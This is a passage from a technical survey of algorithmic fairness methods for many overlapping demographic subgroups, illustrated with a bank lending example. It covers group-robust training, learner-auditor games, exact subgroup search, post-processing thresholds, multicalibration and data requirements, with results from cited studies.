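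An adversary also provides weak evidence about small subgroups. In the loan example, non-white women make up 1% of all applicants, 0.5% of those approved and 1.3% of those refused. An adversary that picks the most likely subgroup would never predict "non-white woman", even though their approval rate is half the overall rate. An adversary that outputs probabilities can detect the difference, but only if it was trained on enough non-white women to estimate it. An adversary may fail because the classifier is fair or because the adversary is poor. Monnier and colleagues count people directly instead, partly to avoid the instability of methods that can underestimate the dependence.

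### Training for the worst-off group

The bank could also stop comparing groups and just try to reduce the error of whichever group has the highest. This approach is called minimax fairness, because it minimises the maximum group error:

minimise over classifiers f: max_g error_g(f)

Group distributionally robust optimization has the same objective but a different motivation. It looks for a classifier that would perform well under any mixture of the groups, and the worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst-off group. A common algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and repeats two steps:

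1. Adjust the classifier to reduce the weighted average of the group errors, Σ q_g · error_g.
2. Multiply each weight by e^(η · error_g), where η sets how quickly the weights change, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Groups with high errors gain weight, so the next adjustment concentrates on them. The reductions method updates its multipliers with the same kind of exponential rule, but its multipliers depend on differences between groups, while these weights depend only on error. Weighting by error removes one incentive to level down, because making the classifier worse for the best-off group brings no benefit unless it also helps the worst-off one. The objective still allows such a decline, as long as the best-off group does not become the worst-off.

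The update shifts weight toward a group with a high observed error, even if its true error is not high. Suppose the bank has one group of 1,000 people and another of 10, and the classifier's true error rate is 20% for both. By chance, it misclassifies four of the ten, an observed error of 40%. Four or more errors would occur 12% of the time. If η is 1, the small group's weight grows by a factor of e^(0.4 − 0.2) = 1.22 per round relative to the large group's. If the groups start with equal weights and the errors do not change, the ratio is 55 to 1 after 20 rounds. The ten people then have 98% of the total weight, and each counts about 5,500 times as much as a member of the large group.

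With many small subgroups, at least one is almost certain to have an observed error rate far above its true rate by chance. If 20 subgroups of ten people each have a true error rate of 20%, there is a 92% chance that at least one has an observed error rate of 40% or more.

A flexible classifier can memorise the ten outcomes. The small group's training error then falls to zero, its weight drops and the training looks successful, but new members of the group may fare no better than before. A simple classifier may be unable to fit the ten outcomes, particularly if some of them were recorded wrongly. The weight then stays on the small group, and the classifier becomes less accurate for everyone else without helping that group. The same thing can happen without sampling error if outcomes in one group are harder to predict. Requiring a minimum group size or capping the weights limits the damage,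 but also limits how much the method can help a small group that really is badly treated.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

All of these methods calculate something for every group in every round. That becomes impossible when there are dozens of attributes, or when attributes such as income are continuous and can define subgroups in endless ways. Kearns and colleagues replace the list with a search. Their method is a game between two algorithms, a learner that trains classifiers and an auditor that looks for unfairly treated subgroups. For false positive rates, the version they implemented works as follows:

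1. The learner trains a classifier to minimise error.
2. The auditor takes the average of all classifiers so far and looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, meaning its size-weighted disparity in false positive rates, where only members with negative outcomes count towards its size.
3. If the violation exceeds the tolerance γ, the auditor changes the costs. When the subgroup's false positive rate is too high, a false positive for one of its members becomes more expensive. When the rate is too low, it becomes cheaper.
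4. The learner trains a new classifier using the average of all the auditor's cost changes so far, and the game returns to step 2.
5. After many rounds, the method outputs a randomized classifier that picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision.

The averaging matters because individual rounds tend to overcorrect. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tracked the disparities on data about violent crime in US communities. At first, the false positive rate was higher for communities with many white residents and relatively few Black residents. By round 7 it was higher for predominantly Black communities, and by round 13 the disparity had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds the disparities had almost disappeared.

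The size-weighted violation in this game already includes each group's share, so the costs are not divided by that share as they are in the reductions method. A subgroup of ten people therefore rarely affects training. This leaves the subgroup unprotected, but it also keeps the subgroup's noise from dominating training, as it can in worst-group training.

### Why the search is hard

Finding the most unfair subgroup is equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Suppose the classifier approves half of all applicants. Any subgroup g can serve as a prediction rule. If its approval rate is above average, guess that its members were approved and that everyone else was refused, and if its rate is below average, guess the reverse. The accuracy of this rule is exactly

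50% + 2 · w_g · |r_g − r|

In the gerrymandering example, Black men are 25% of applicants and all of them are approved, compared with 50% of applicants overall. Their size-weighted violation is 0.25 · 0.50 = 0.125, which implies that the rule "approved if a Black man" is 75% accurate. A direct count confirms this, since the rule is wrong only for white women. The subgroup with the largest violation therefore gives the most accurate rule.

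Kearns and colleagues use this connection to prove that auditing is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule of a given form that beats guessing, even if no such rule fits perfectly. Theorists have strong evidence that no algorithm can always solve it in a reasonable time, even for simple rules such as "Black and female and over 60". The difficulty comes from the number of attributes. A computer can check all 89 groups in the loan example almost instantly, but each additional two-valued attribute triples the number of combinations.

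The connection is also useful in practice, because ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules even though they cannot guarantee the best one. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression for both players. The auditor's subgroups are therefore linear: the auditor multiplies each protected attribute by a coefficient, adds the results and counts everyone whose total is above a threshold as a member.

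Their theory includes a second version of the game with a proven limit on the number of rounds, but the limit is very high. With 2,000 records, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100 million rounds, and each round requires training many classifiers. They instead implemented the simpler version, which is proven to converge only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

### The test with 18 protected attributes

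The main test used the Communities and Crime data, which covers 1,994 US communities. The classifier predicted whether a community was in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes included the percentage of residents in each of several racial groups, each group's average income, and the racial make-up of the police. A false positive was a community wrongly labelled as high-crime.

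Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. With almost no fairness requirement, the classifier had an error rate of 12% and a size-weighted violation of 0.025. Removing every violation that the auditor could find raised the error rate to 21%, compared with 30% for a classifier that labels every community low-crime. Intermediate settings look more attractive. In the follow-up study, Kearns and colleagues reduced the violation from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a weight of 10%, this reduces the disparity from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

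At a tolerance of 0.005, though, a subgroup can have any false positive rate if it includes fewer than ten communities without high crime, since ten is about 0.5% of 1,994. The test shows that the method can handle many attributes at once, but it shows little about fairness to individual people because each row in the dataset is a place.

The follow-up study also used samples of law students, school students and people in the Adult data. On the Adult sample, error and unfairness were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers could still pick good classifiers from those the game had produced, but could not rely on the last one.

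An imperfect auditor finds violations that are real in the training data, but it may miss worse ones. To check, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes to two and tested a grid of 400 subgroups directly. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028, so the auditor had not missed anything important. This kind of check is not feasible with 18 attributes.

### An exact search

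Mixed-integer optimization, which solves problems where some variables must be whole numbers, can replace the imperfect auditor with one that proves its answer. Němeček and colleagues define a subgroup by a list of yes-or-no variables, such as whether "female" is part of the definition. A solver tries combinations of these variables and uses bounds to rule out many others without testing each one. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no subgroup of the chosen kind has a larger violation than the one it found.

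Training uses the same technique:

1. The solver finds a classifier with a low error rate.
2. A second search looks for any subgroup with a size-weighted violation above γ.
3. If the search finds one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup, rejects the classifier and looks for another.
4. If the search proves that there is no such subgroup, the classifier is acceptable, and the solver continues to look for a more accurate one.

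Němeček and colleagues tested the method on five datasets from the 2018 US census survey of California. The table shows the number of possible subgroups, including those defined by partial combinations of attributes, and the average number for which the solver had to add a constraint.

| Prediction task | Protected attributes | Possible subgroups | Constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
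| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11.6 million | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18.4 million | 22.5 |
| Public health coverage | 12 | 56.0 million | 9.9 |

A few constraints are enough because subgroups overlap. Correcting the rate for women also changes the rates for white women and for women over 60, so most of the millions of possible constraints hold without being added.

The solver certifies that no large subgroup has a large disparity in false positive rates in the 10,000 training records used for each run, but this guarantee is not useful for a subgroup of 30. In the dataset with 12 attributes, each person belongs to 4,095 of the 56 million subgroups, so the average subgroup has fewer than one member. The tolerance for four of the datasets was 0.01, which means that only a subgroup with more than 100 people with negative outcomes could violate it.

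Computing time is the other limit. Training could take up to four hours on a machine with 16 processor cores, and each search for a violating subgroup could take up to five minutes. If a search runs out of time without finding a violating subgroup, one may still exist. The models were also simple, mostly linear classifiers. When Němeček and colleagues tried sets of three rules, the solver sometimes failed to find an accurate model in the time available. They suggest using the subgroup search with other training methods, including those for neural networks, though the solver would then no longer guarantee the best classifier.

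Given samples of 50,000 records and the same linear definition of subgroups, the solver consistently found subgroups with notably larger violations than GerryFair, the earlier software from Kearns and colleagues, did. GerryFair's failure to find a violation is therefore weak evidence that none exists. On the public health coverage task, GerryFair's classifier was also less accurate than the solver's and exceeded the tolerance even on the training data.

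The solver's subgroups can also be easier to understand. On the travel time data, it identified white women as the most unfairly represented subgroup. The linear version gave a formula with 18 coefficients, which makes it hard to tell who belongs to the group.

### Constraints that hold only on the training data

Even a perfect search covers only the people in the training data, so a classifier that treats subgroups equally there may treat them unequally among new people. In the earlier calculation of chance gaps, 32 subgroups of 50 people with the same true approval rate had an expected largest gap of 29 points. Because that gap came from sampling error, removing it from the training data by raising the approval rates of subgroups that look disadvantaged and lowering the others would create an expected gap of about 29 points among new applicants.

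This worst case arises only if the classifier can adjust each subgroup's rate separately. A model with few parameters cannot, so it overfits less, but it may also be unable to correct a real disparity in one subgroup without changing the rates of others. The reductions method and unweighted penalties are the most prone to this overfitting when the list includes many small subgroups, because they push every rate towards equality, even when there are too few data to estimate it.

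Kearns and colleagues measured both error and unfairness on the training data in all their experiments with the learner-auditor game and left tests on new data to later work, so their results cannot show how much the method overfits. Overfitting is the greatest concern for their smallest dataset, which has 396 students and five protected attributes. On that dataset, the method reduced the fairness violation to zero while the error rate rose by only two percentage points, which could partly reflect memorisation.

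Němeček and colleagues tested their classifiers on 10,000 records that they had kept out of training. Violations were usually somewhat above the tolerance, but most were less than 1.5 times the tolerance, and they were well below those of a classifier trained without constraints. When the method searched linear subgroups, which include all the simple combinations and many more, the classifiers usually met the tolerance on the new data too. Constraining more subgroups than necessary probably left a margin for error.

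These results are encouraging for large subgroups but do not extend to small ones. Weighting by subgroup size shrinks the sampling error along with the disparity. In a sample of 10,000 people, the estimated rate for a subgroup with a 1% share has a standard error of up to 0.05, but multiplying by the share reduces this to 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. The size-weighted violation can therefore be almost the same in new data, while the subgroup's actual approval rate or error rate remains very uncertain.

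Checking the rates themselves requires held-out members of each subgroup. If the bank keeps a quarter of its data for testing, as Agarwal and colleagues did, a subgroup of 50 has about 12 people in the test set. If the classifier approves half of them, the standard error of that rate is about 14 percentage points, so the test cannot show whether the constraint holds on held-out data or fails badly.

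## Post-processing with many groups: separate thresholds and repeated score corrections

Post-processing adjusts a finished classifier's decisions or scores separately for each group, preferably using data held out from training. Forty subgroups need up to forty adjustments, and a subgroup with a dozen held-out members provides very little data for estimating one.

### The equalized-odds linear program

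The method of Hardt and colleagues starts with a classifier's yes-or-no decisions and reverses some of them at random. Each group has two probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that the bank approves a person whom the classifier approved.
- p₀ is the chance that the bank approves a person whom the classifier refused.

If the classifier has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f in a group, the new rates are

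new true positive rate = p₁ · t + p₀ · (1 − t)

new false positive rate = p₁ · f + p₀ · (1 − f)

Both formulas are linear in p₁ and p₀, and so is the expected cost of the bank's mistakes. Minimizing that cost under equalized odds is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. With k groups, the variables are 2k probabilities, and setting each group's two error rates equal to those of the first group adds 2(k − 1) equalities. Forty groups give 80 variables and 78 equalities.

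The difference is always two because the bank chooses only two numbers, the shared false positive rate and the shared true positive rate. The formulas then give each group's probabilities, as long as the classifier does better than guessing in that group. But they may give a probability below 0 or above 1, in which case the group cannot reach the shared rates.

On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the pairs of rates that a group can reach form a parallelogram. Its corners are the results of four rules: refuse everyone (0, 0), approve everyone (1, 1), keep every decision (f, t) and reverse every decision (1 − f, 1 − t). The shared pair must lie inside every group's parallelogram. Adding a group adds another parallelogram, so the region common to all of them can only shrink or stay the same.

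### What a third group costs

Suppose half the applicants in each of three groups would repay, and wrongly approving an applicant costs the bank as much as wrongly refusing one.

| Group | False positive rate | True positive rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 27.5% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 30% |

If the bank considers only A and B, the best shared pair of rates is a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 60%. The bank achieves these rates by approving one in nine of the people in A whom the classifier refused and refusing a third of the people in B whom the classifier approved. Both groups now have an error rate of 30%, which is higher than either had before.

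Group C cannot reach this pair because its true positive rate is twice its false positive rate, and refusing some of its approved members at random lowers both rates in proportion. So at a false positive rate of 20%, its true positive rate is at most 40%. With C included, the best pair that all the groups can share is a false positive rate of 33.3% and a true positive rate of 66.7%.

| Group | Approvals kept (p₁) | Refusals turned into approvals (p₀) |
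|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 26% |
| B | 72% | 17% |
| C | 83% | 0% |

All three groups now have an error rate of 33.3%, which is higher than any group's original rate, so this is a clear case of levelling down.

C would raise everyone's error rate by the same amount even if it made up only 1% of applicants. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives the bank a strong incentive to collect better information about small groups. But the incentive is of little use if there are no more people to collect information about, and in the meantime the small group's sampling error affects everyone.

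Suppose the bank's sample contains ten members of C who would repay and ten who would default, and the classifier approves five of the defaulters instead of the expected four. The program then estimates C's false positive rate at 50%. It sets a shared false positive rate of 45.5% and a shared true positive rate of 72.7%, which raises the error rate in A and B to 36.4%. Equalized odds also fails, because C's actual false positive rate after the adjustment is 36.4%, 9 points below that of A and B.

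### Thresholds on a score

A score contains more information than a decision, so the bank can usually do better by giving each group its own threshold. As the threshold falls, the false positive rate and the true positive rate both rise, and the pairs of rates trace the ROC curve. The bank can also reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds. The shared pair must now lie on or below every group's curve, so the bank's best option at each false positive rate is on the lowest curve.

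Hardt and colleagues worked through an example with four groups, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Their hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers if at least 82% of them do not default. The table compares its profit under different rules with the most it could make by setting each group's threshold for profit alone.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
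| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity does, because it requires the lender to classify every group as badly as the group whose scores are least informative.

Equal opportunity and demographic parity targets remain achievable however many groups are added, because each criterion constrains only one rate per group, and a single threshold can set that rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. Adding a group may still increase the accuracy lost in meeting a target.

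Sampling error remains. If the bank sets a subgroup's threshold to approve 12 of its 30 sampled members, the approval rate among new members will typically be about 9 points above or below the 40% target.

The smallest groups also get the largest adjustments. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, proved that with two groups, the most accurate classifier satisfying demographic parity moves each group's threshold away from 50% by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share. If one group has 90% of applicants and the other 10%, and the large group's threshold rises to 52.2%, the small group's falls to 30%. This minimises mistakes because changing a small group's approval rate by one percentage point alters fewer decisions. However, the bank then makes its largest adjustments to the groups for which its estimates are worst.

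### Overlapping groups still need subgroup thresholds

Yang and colleagues proved that even if a bank requires fairness only on the 11 marginal groups, the best classifier still uses a separate rule for each intersectional subgroup, so the bank would still have forty thresholds. For demographic parity, each marginal group has an adjustment, and a person's threshold is the usual one plus the adjustments for all the marginal groups they belong to.

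Suppose the usual threshold is 50%, and the adjustments are −6 points for Black applicants, +2 for white applicants, −4 for women and +4 for men. The thresholds are then 40% for Black women, 48% for Black men, 48% for white women and 56% for white men. With five races, two genders and four age bands, 11 adjustments produce 40 thresholds.

This requires less data, because the bank has to estimate approval rates for only 11 groups, and the smallest of them is much larger than the smallest subgroup. The guarantee Yang and colleagues prove depends on the size of the smallest group the bank asks to protect. But the bank gets fairness only for the marginal groups. In Kearns and colleagues' gerrymandering example, all the adjustments would be zero.

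The scores must also be accurate for each subgroup. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of the method. The first estimates everyone's probabilities once and then changes only the adjustments, while the second retrains the classifier in every round. On the Communities and Crime data, the first took 11.5 seconds on average and the second took 684. But the first seemed to violate its fairness limits more often on new data, and they suggest that errors in the estimated probabilities may be the reason.

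Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds with one rule, which also works when the bank does not know an applicant's group. For each possible decision y, the bank adds up

risk of y + Σ (probability of belonging to group k) · (weight for y and k)

and picks the decision with the smallest total. Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying, so that approval has a risk of 0.55 and refusal a risk of 0.45. Let the weight on approval be −0.20 for women and +0.05 for men, with no weights on refusal. If the applicant's other features suggest an 80% chance of being a woman, the total for approval is 0.55 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.40, and the bank approves. If they suggest a 40% chance, the total is 0.55 − 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.50, and the bank refuses. Two women with the same chance of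 repaying can therefore get different decisions because one has a more typically female record.

A linear program finds the weights. Xian and Zhao keep it small by comparing each group's rate with a common central value instead of with every other group's rate. If every rate is within α/2 of that value, no two rates differ by more than α, so 40 groups need 40 comparisons instead of 780. The number of weights still grows quickly with intersectional subgroups, because each combination of decision and group has its own weight.

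| Two-valued attributes | Weights for marginal groups | Weights for intersectional subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 64 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,048 |

These figures are for demographic parity. Equalized odds doubles them, because it splits each group by true outcome.

### One attribute after another

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier proposed a sequential method in 2024 that changes scores instead of decisions. It moves the scores of men and women towards a shared distribution, then adjusts the resulting scores in the same way for race and each remaining attribute. The goal is to give scores the same distribution across the values of each attribute, and the bank can correct some attributes more fully than others.

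Meeting that aim does not guarantee equal treatment of combinations of attributes. If the Black men and white women in the gerrymandering example all had a score of 80% and everyone else had 20%, the method would make no correction for race or gender.

When attributes are correlated, a later correction can also undo part of an earlier one, as happened when the employer in the pre-processing example multiplied race weights by gender weights. Comparing men with women separately within each race would solve both problems. But the bank would then have to estimate a score distribution for every subgroup, and avoiding that is the main practical reason to correct for one attribute at a time.

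### Multicalibration

How well thresholds work depends on how accurate the scores are. If a score of 60% means a 78% chance of repayment for Black women and a 60% chance for white men, a bank that lends to everyone above 65% will refuse many Black women who are better risks than some of the white men it approves. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn scores into fair decisions for intersecting groups. Xian and Zhao cite a proof that this kind of post-processing can match in-processing if the scores are multicalibrated.

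Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be right on average within every group of a chosen collection and at every level of the score. The groups may overlap. In practice, the bank divides the scores into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and requires

| average outcome − average score | ≤ α, for every group g and every score bin v

where both averages cover only the members of g whose scores are in v.

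Ordinary calibration compares predicted and actual outcome rates in each score bin for the whole population, so a score that is too low for one group and too high for another can pass. Multicalibration also makes this comparison within each group. Unlike equalized odds, it does not in principle become impossible or require giving up more accuracy as groups are added, because scoring everyone by their true probability would satisfy it for all groups at once. It does not equalize approval rates or error rates.

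Many papers use a version that weights a group's error by its share of the bin. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) multiplies each person's error by 1 if they belong to the group and 0 otherwise, then averages over the whole bin. If a group makes up 1% of a bin and its scores are 50 percentage points too low, it contributes an error of only 0.005. The size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues discounts small groups in the same way, so a reader should check which version a guarantee refers to.

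The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works as follows:

1. Divide the scores into bins.
2. Look for a group and a bin where the average outcome differs from the average score by more than α.
3. Add the difference to the scores of the group's members in that bin.
4. Put everyone into bins again, according to the new scores, and return to step 2. Stop when no group and bin exceed the tolerance.

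The bank keeps a list of the corrections. To score a new applicant, it starts with the original model's score and applies every correction that fits the applicant, in the order the corrections were made.

### Two rounds on overlapping groups

Suppose 1,000 people all have a score of 60%, the only groups in the collection are women and Black people, and the tolerance is 2 points. The bins are 10 points wide, so scores from 60% up to 70% fall in the same bin.

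| Group | People | Repaid | Original score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| White women | 300 | 62% | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| Black men | 300 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Black women | 100 | 78% | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| All women | 400 | 66% | 60% | 66% | 66.75% |
| All Black people | 400 | 64.5% | 60% | 61.5% | 64.5% |

The largest error at the start is for women, whose scores are 6 points too low on average. Round 1 adds 6 points to every woman's score. This also raises the average for Black people from 60% to 61.5%, but that is still 3 points too low, so round 2 adds 3 points to every Black person's score. This raises the average for women again, to 66.75%, which is 0.75 points too high but within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

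Both groups now pass, but the scores of Black women are still 9 points too low, and the scores of white women and Black men are less accurate than before. White women's scores were 2 points too low and are now 4 points too high. Black men's scores were exactly right and are now 3 points too high. The algorithm corrected the averages of the groups on its list, but most of the error in both averages came from Black women, a subgroup that was not on the list.

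If the bank adds Black women to the collection, round 3 raises their scores by 9 points to 78%, which takes them out of the bin. The only women left in it are white, so the next round lowers their scores by 4 points. Black men are the only Black people left, so round 5 lowers their scores by 3 points. All four subgroups end up with the right average.

The process always ends, because each correction makes the scores more accurate on the data it uses. If a fraction w of people receives a correction of Δ, the mean squared error falls by w · Δ². Round 1 reduces it by 0.4 · 0.06² = 0.00144. Since this error is always between 0 and 1, there can be at most 1/(w · α²) rounds if every correction covers at least a fraction w of the data and is larger than the tolerance α. With a minimum fraction of 0.5% and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 80,000 rounds. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration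 for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes the drawback that the predictor becomes more complex with each correction.

### Small groups, minimum shares and multiaccuracy

Error on the correction data can fall just because the algorithm has memorised that data. Suppose the true repayment rate for Black women in the bin was 60%, but the data included only ten of them and eight repaid. The algorithm would raise the scores of all future Black women in the bin by 20 points, although the original score was right. With ten people and a true rate of 60%, eight or more would repay 17% of the time.

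To limit this, practical versions leave out groups below a minimum share of the population. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the original guarantee also assumes a minimum group size and leaves part of the population uncovered. The amount of data needed grows as the minimum share falls.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, protected only groups with more than 0.5% of the data. They describe this as a compromise, since protecting smaller groups leads to overfitting, and protecting only larger ones makes the guarantee little better than ordinary calibration. Even in a dataset of 10,000 people, a group with 0.5% of the data has only 50 members. If the bank reserves 40% of its data for corrections, 20 of them are available, or two for each of ten bins.

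Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement that needs less data. Each group's average score has to match its average outcome only overall, not within each score bin. For a subgroup of 30 people with a 50% repayment rate, the average outcome has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the 30 were spread evenly over ten bins, the standard error in each bin would be 29 percentage points.

The weakness of multiaccuracy is that errors at different scores can cancel. Suppose a group has 100 members with a score of 20%, of whom 35% repay, and 100 members with a score of 80%, of whom 65% repay. The average score and the average outcome are both 50%, so the scores are multiaccurate for this group. But a bank that lends to people with at least a 70% chance of repaying would approve the second hundred by mistake. Multiaccuracy is a reasonable goal for a subgroup of tens of people, as long as nobody treats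 it as evidence that each score matches the repayment rate of the people who receive it.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse a way to avoid repeated binning. Each round trains a new model that receives the previous score as an extra feature, and the scores go into bins only once, at the end. The result is multiaccurate if the new model can only add a correction for a whole group, and multicalibrated if it can also restrict the correction to a range of scores. The bank can choose the bin width after training. However, the method's more flexible models need more examples to train, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that it does not necessarily need fewer examples in total than the standard approach.

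### When the correction is worth the data

The bank could usually have used the people it sets aside for corrections to train its model instead. Hansen and colleagues tested whether holding them back is worthwhile, using five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tabular datasets alone. The table shows the calibration error of the worst-off group in MEPS, a survey of medical expenses with about 10,000 records. Isotonic regression is an older method that ignores groups and fits a single rising curve from scores to outcomes.

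| Model | No correction | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The first three models have fairly well-calibrated scores to begin with, and the algorithm did not help them. It clearly helped the other three.

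The repeated 0.104 is odd, and accuracy after correction was also the same for all six models, at 83.5%. One setting that Hansen and colleagues tried used all the training data for corrections, leaving none to train the original model. The most likely explanation is that this setting was selected. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 83% of the people in MEPS have the more common outcome, so the corrected scores were hardly more accurate than one prediction for everyone. A score can have a low calibration error for the worst-off group and still barely distinguish between people.

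On HMDA, a dataset of mortgage applications, the correction helped the better-calibrated models, lowering the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. For neural networks on this dataset, the worst group's calibration was best when 40% of the data was used for correction, but accuracy was best with 10%, and about 2 percentage points higher than with 40%. Using the same data for training and correction avoids this tradeoff and sometimes worked as well, but on a credit card dataset it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

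Results were better for text and images, where the datasets are larger. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm improved the worst group's calibration in five of six cases. For a vision model that detects tumours in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

The evidence on language models is more mixed. DistilBERT, a small language model, estimated whether online comments were toxic. The groups included comments that mentioned Muslims or Black people. The worst group's error fell from 0.060 to 0.043 with the Hébert-Johnson algorithm, but to 0.032 with isotonic regression. For a neural network that rated product reviews, the algorithm did better than isotonic regression (0.047 against 0.078), though accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence scores and added early stopping to prevent overfitting, but as far as Hansen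 and colleagues know, that work did not include results for protected groups.

Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group's calibration. This is sensible for groups of a few hundred or more. A bank with a few thousand records and a reasonably calibrated model should probably use nearly all of the records for training.

One way to reduce the cost is to correct the scores with cheaper data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) repeats the experiments with weak labels, which give only partial information about outcomes. Corrections based on weak labels could improve models trained on full labels. They were especially useful for models trained on weak labels, whose scores were worse calibrated at the start. If full outcomes are expensive, a bank could reserve them for training and use weak labels to correct the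 scores.

Tax and colleagues, who developed MCGrad at Meta, report the most favourable results. The bank names the protected attributes but does not have to list groups. Each round uses a set of decision trees, with those attributes and the current score as inputs, to look for regions where the score is wrong. The method stops when another round would make predictions worse on validation data. If the first round would make them worse, the method keeps the original scores.

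Tax and colleagues started with logistic regression on 11 public datasets and measured calibration over a large number of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced the worst group's error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for Hébert-Johnson. MCGrad's reduction depended heavily on the amount of data: it was 93% on an employment dataset with 3.2 million records, but 4% on one with 30,000 and 3% on MEPS.

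Part of the improvement may have little to do with groups, because boosted decision trees are more flexible than logistic regression and the comparison does not include boosted trees trained in the ordinary way. At Meta, MCGrad beat a simpler calibration method on 24 of 27 models that already used boosted trees, which is better evidence that MCGrad itself helps. But those tests measured overall performance, not calibration within subgroups.

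Tax and colleagues also divide each group's calibration error by its standard error before they pick the worst group. This keeps noise from dominating the result, but it makes errors in small groups very hard to detect. A group of 30 people whose scores are 20 points too low gets a value of about 2, while a group of 30,000 whose scores are 2 points too low gets about 7. Even a perfectly calibrated score has an expected value of about 1.6, so the first group's value of 2 would hardly stand out.

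The correction itself has a similar limit. By default, MCGrad makes no correction for a region with fewer than 160 people. A second rule raises this minimum to about 220 where scores are near 10% and to about 1,000 where they are near 2%. A subgroup of 30 can therefore be corrected only together with at least 130 other people, whose errors may be quite different.

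## How much training data a guarantee for many groups requires

MCGrad's minimum of 160 people per correction is a practical rule. Many theorems about large collections of groups give a data requirement that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles one term in the formula. Auditors still run out of people after combining only three or four attributes. This is consistent with the theorems, because they either multiply each group's error by the group's share or cover only groups above a minimum share.

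### Why a million groups can look cheap

M two-valued attributes define 2^M subgroups. Kearns and colleagues remark in a footnote that a dataset of about M/ε² people is enough to estimate an average for every one of them to within ε, so they see the main obstacle as computation. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a subgroup and estimate the fraction of all applicants who belong to it and receive an approval. Everyone in the sample counts towards this estimate, as a 1 or a 0.
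2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the estimate from a sample of n people is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²).
3. By the union bound, the rule that also justifies the Bonferroni correction, the probability that any of the 2^M estimates is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2^M · 2e^(−2nε²).
4. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives n = (M · ln 2 + ln 40) / (2ε²).

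The table uses an error of one percentage point (ε = 0.01).

| Attributes | Subgroups | People needed | Average people per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21,900 | 10,950 |
| 5 | 32 | 35,800 | 1,120 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 53,100 | 52 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87,800 | 0.08 |

In the last row, more than 90% of the subgroups have no members in the sample, but the formula still guarantees every estimate because each one is a fraction of the whole population. If a subgroup contains one applicant in a million, the fraction of all applicants who belong to it and get approved lies between 0 and 0.000001, so an estimate of zero is easily accurate enough. Kearns and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their size-weighted measure that holds simultaneously for every classifier in a given class.

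### The cost of an accurate rate within a group

A bank usually wants to know the approval rate within a subgroup, and only that subgroup's members provide evidence about it, so n in the formula has to be the number of members. With ten attributes and an error of 5 points, the formula gives about 2,120. The bank needs that many people from every subgroup to estimate the approval rates themselves, but only that many in the whole sample if errors are weighted by group share.

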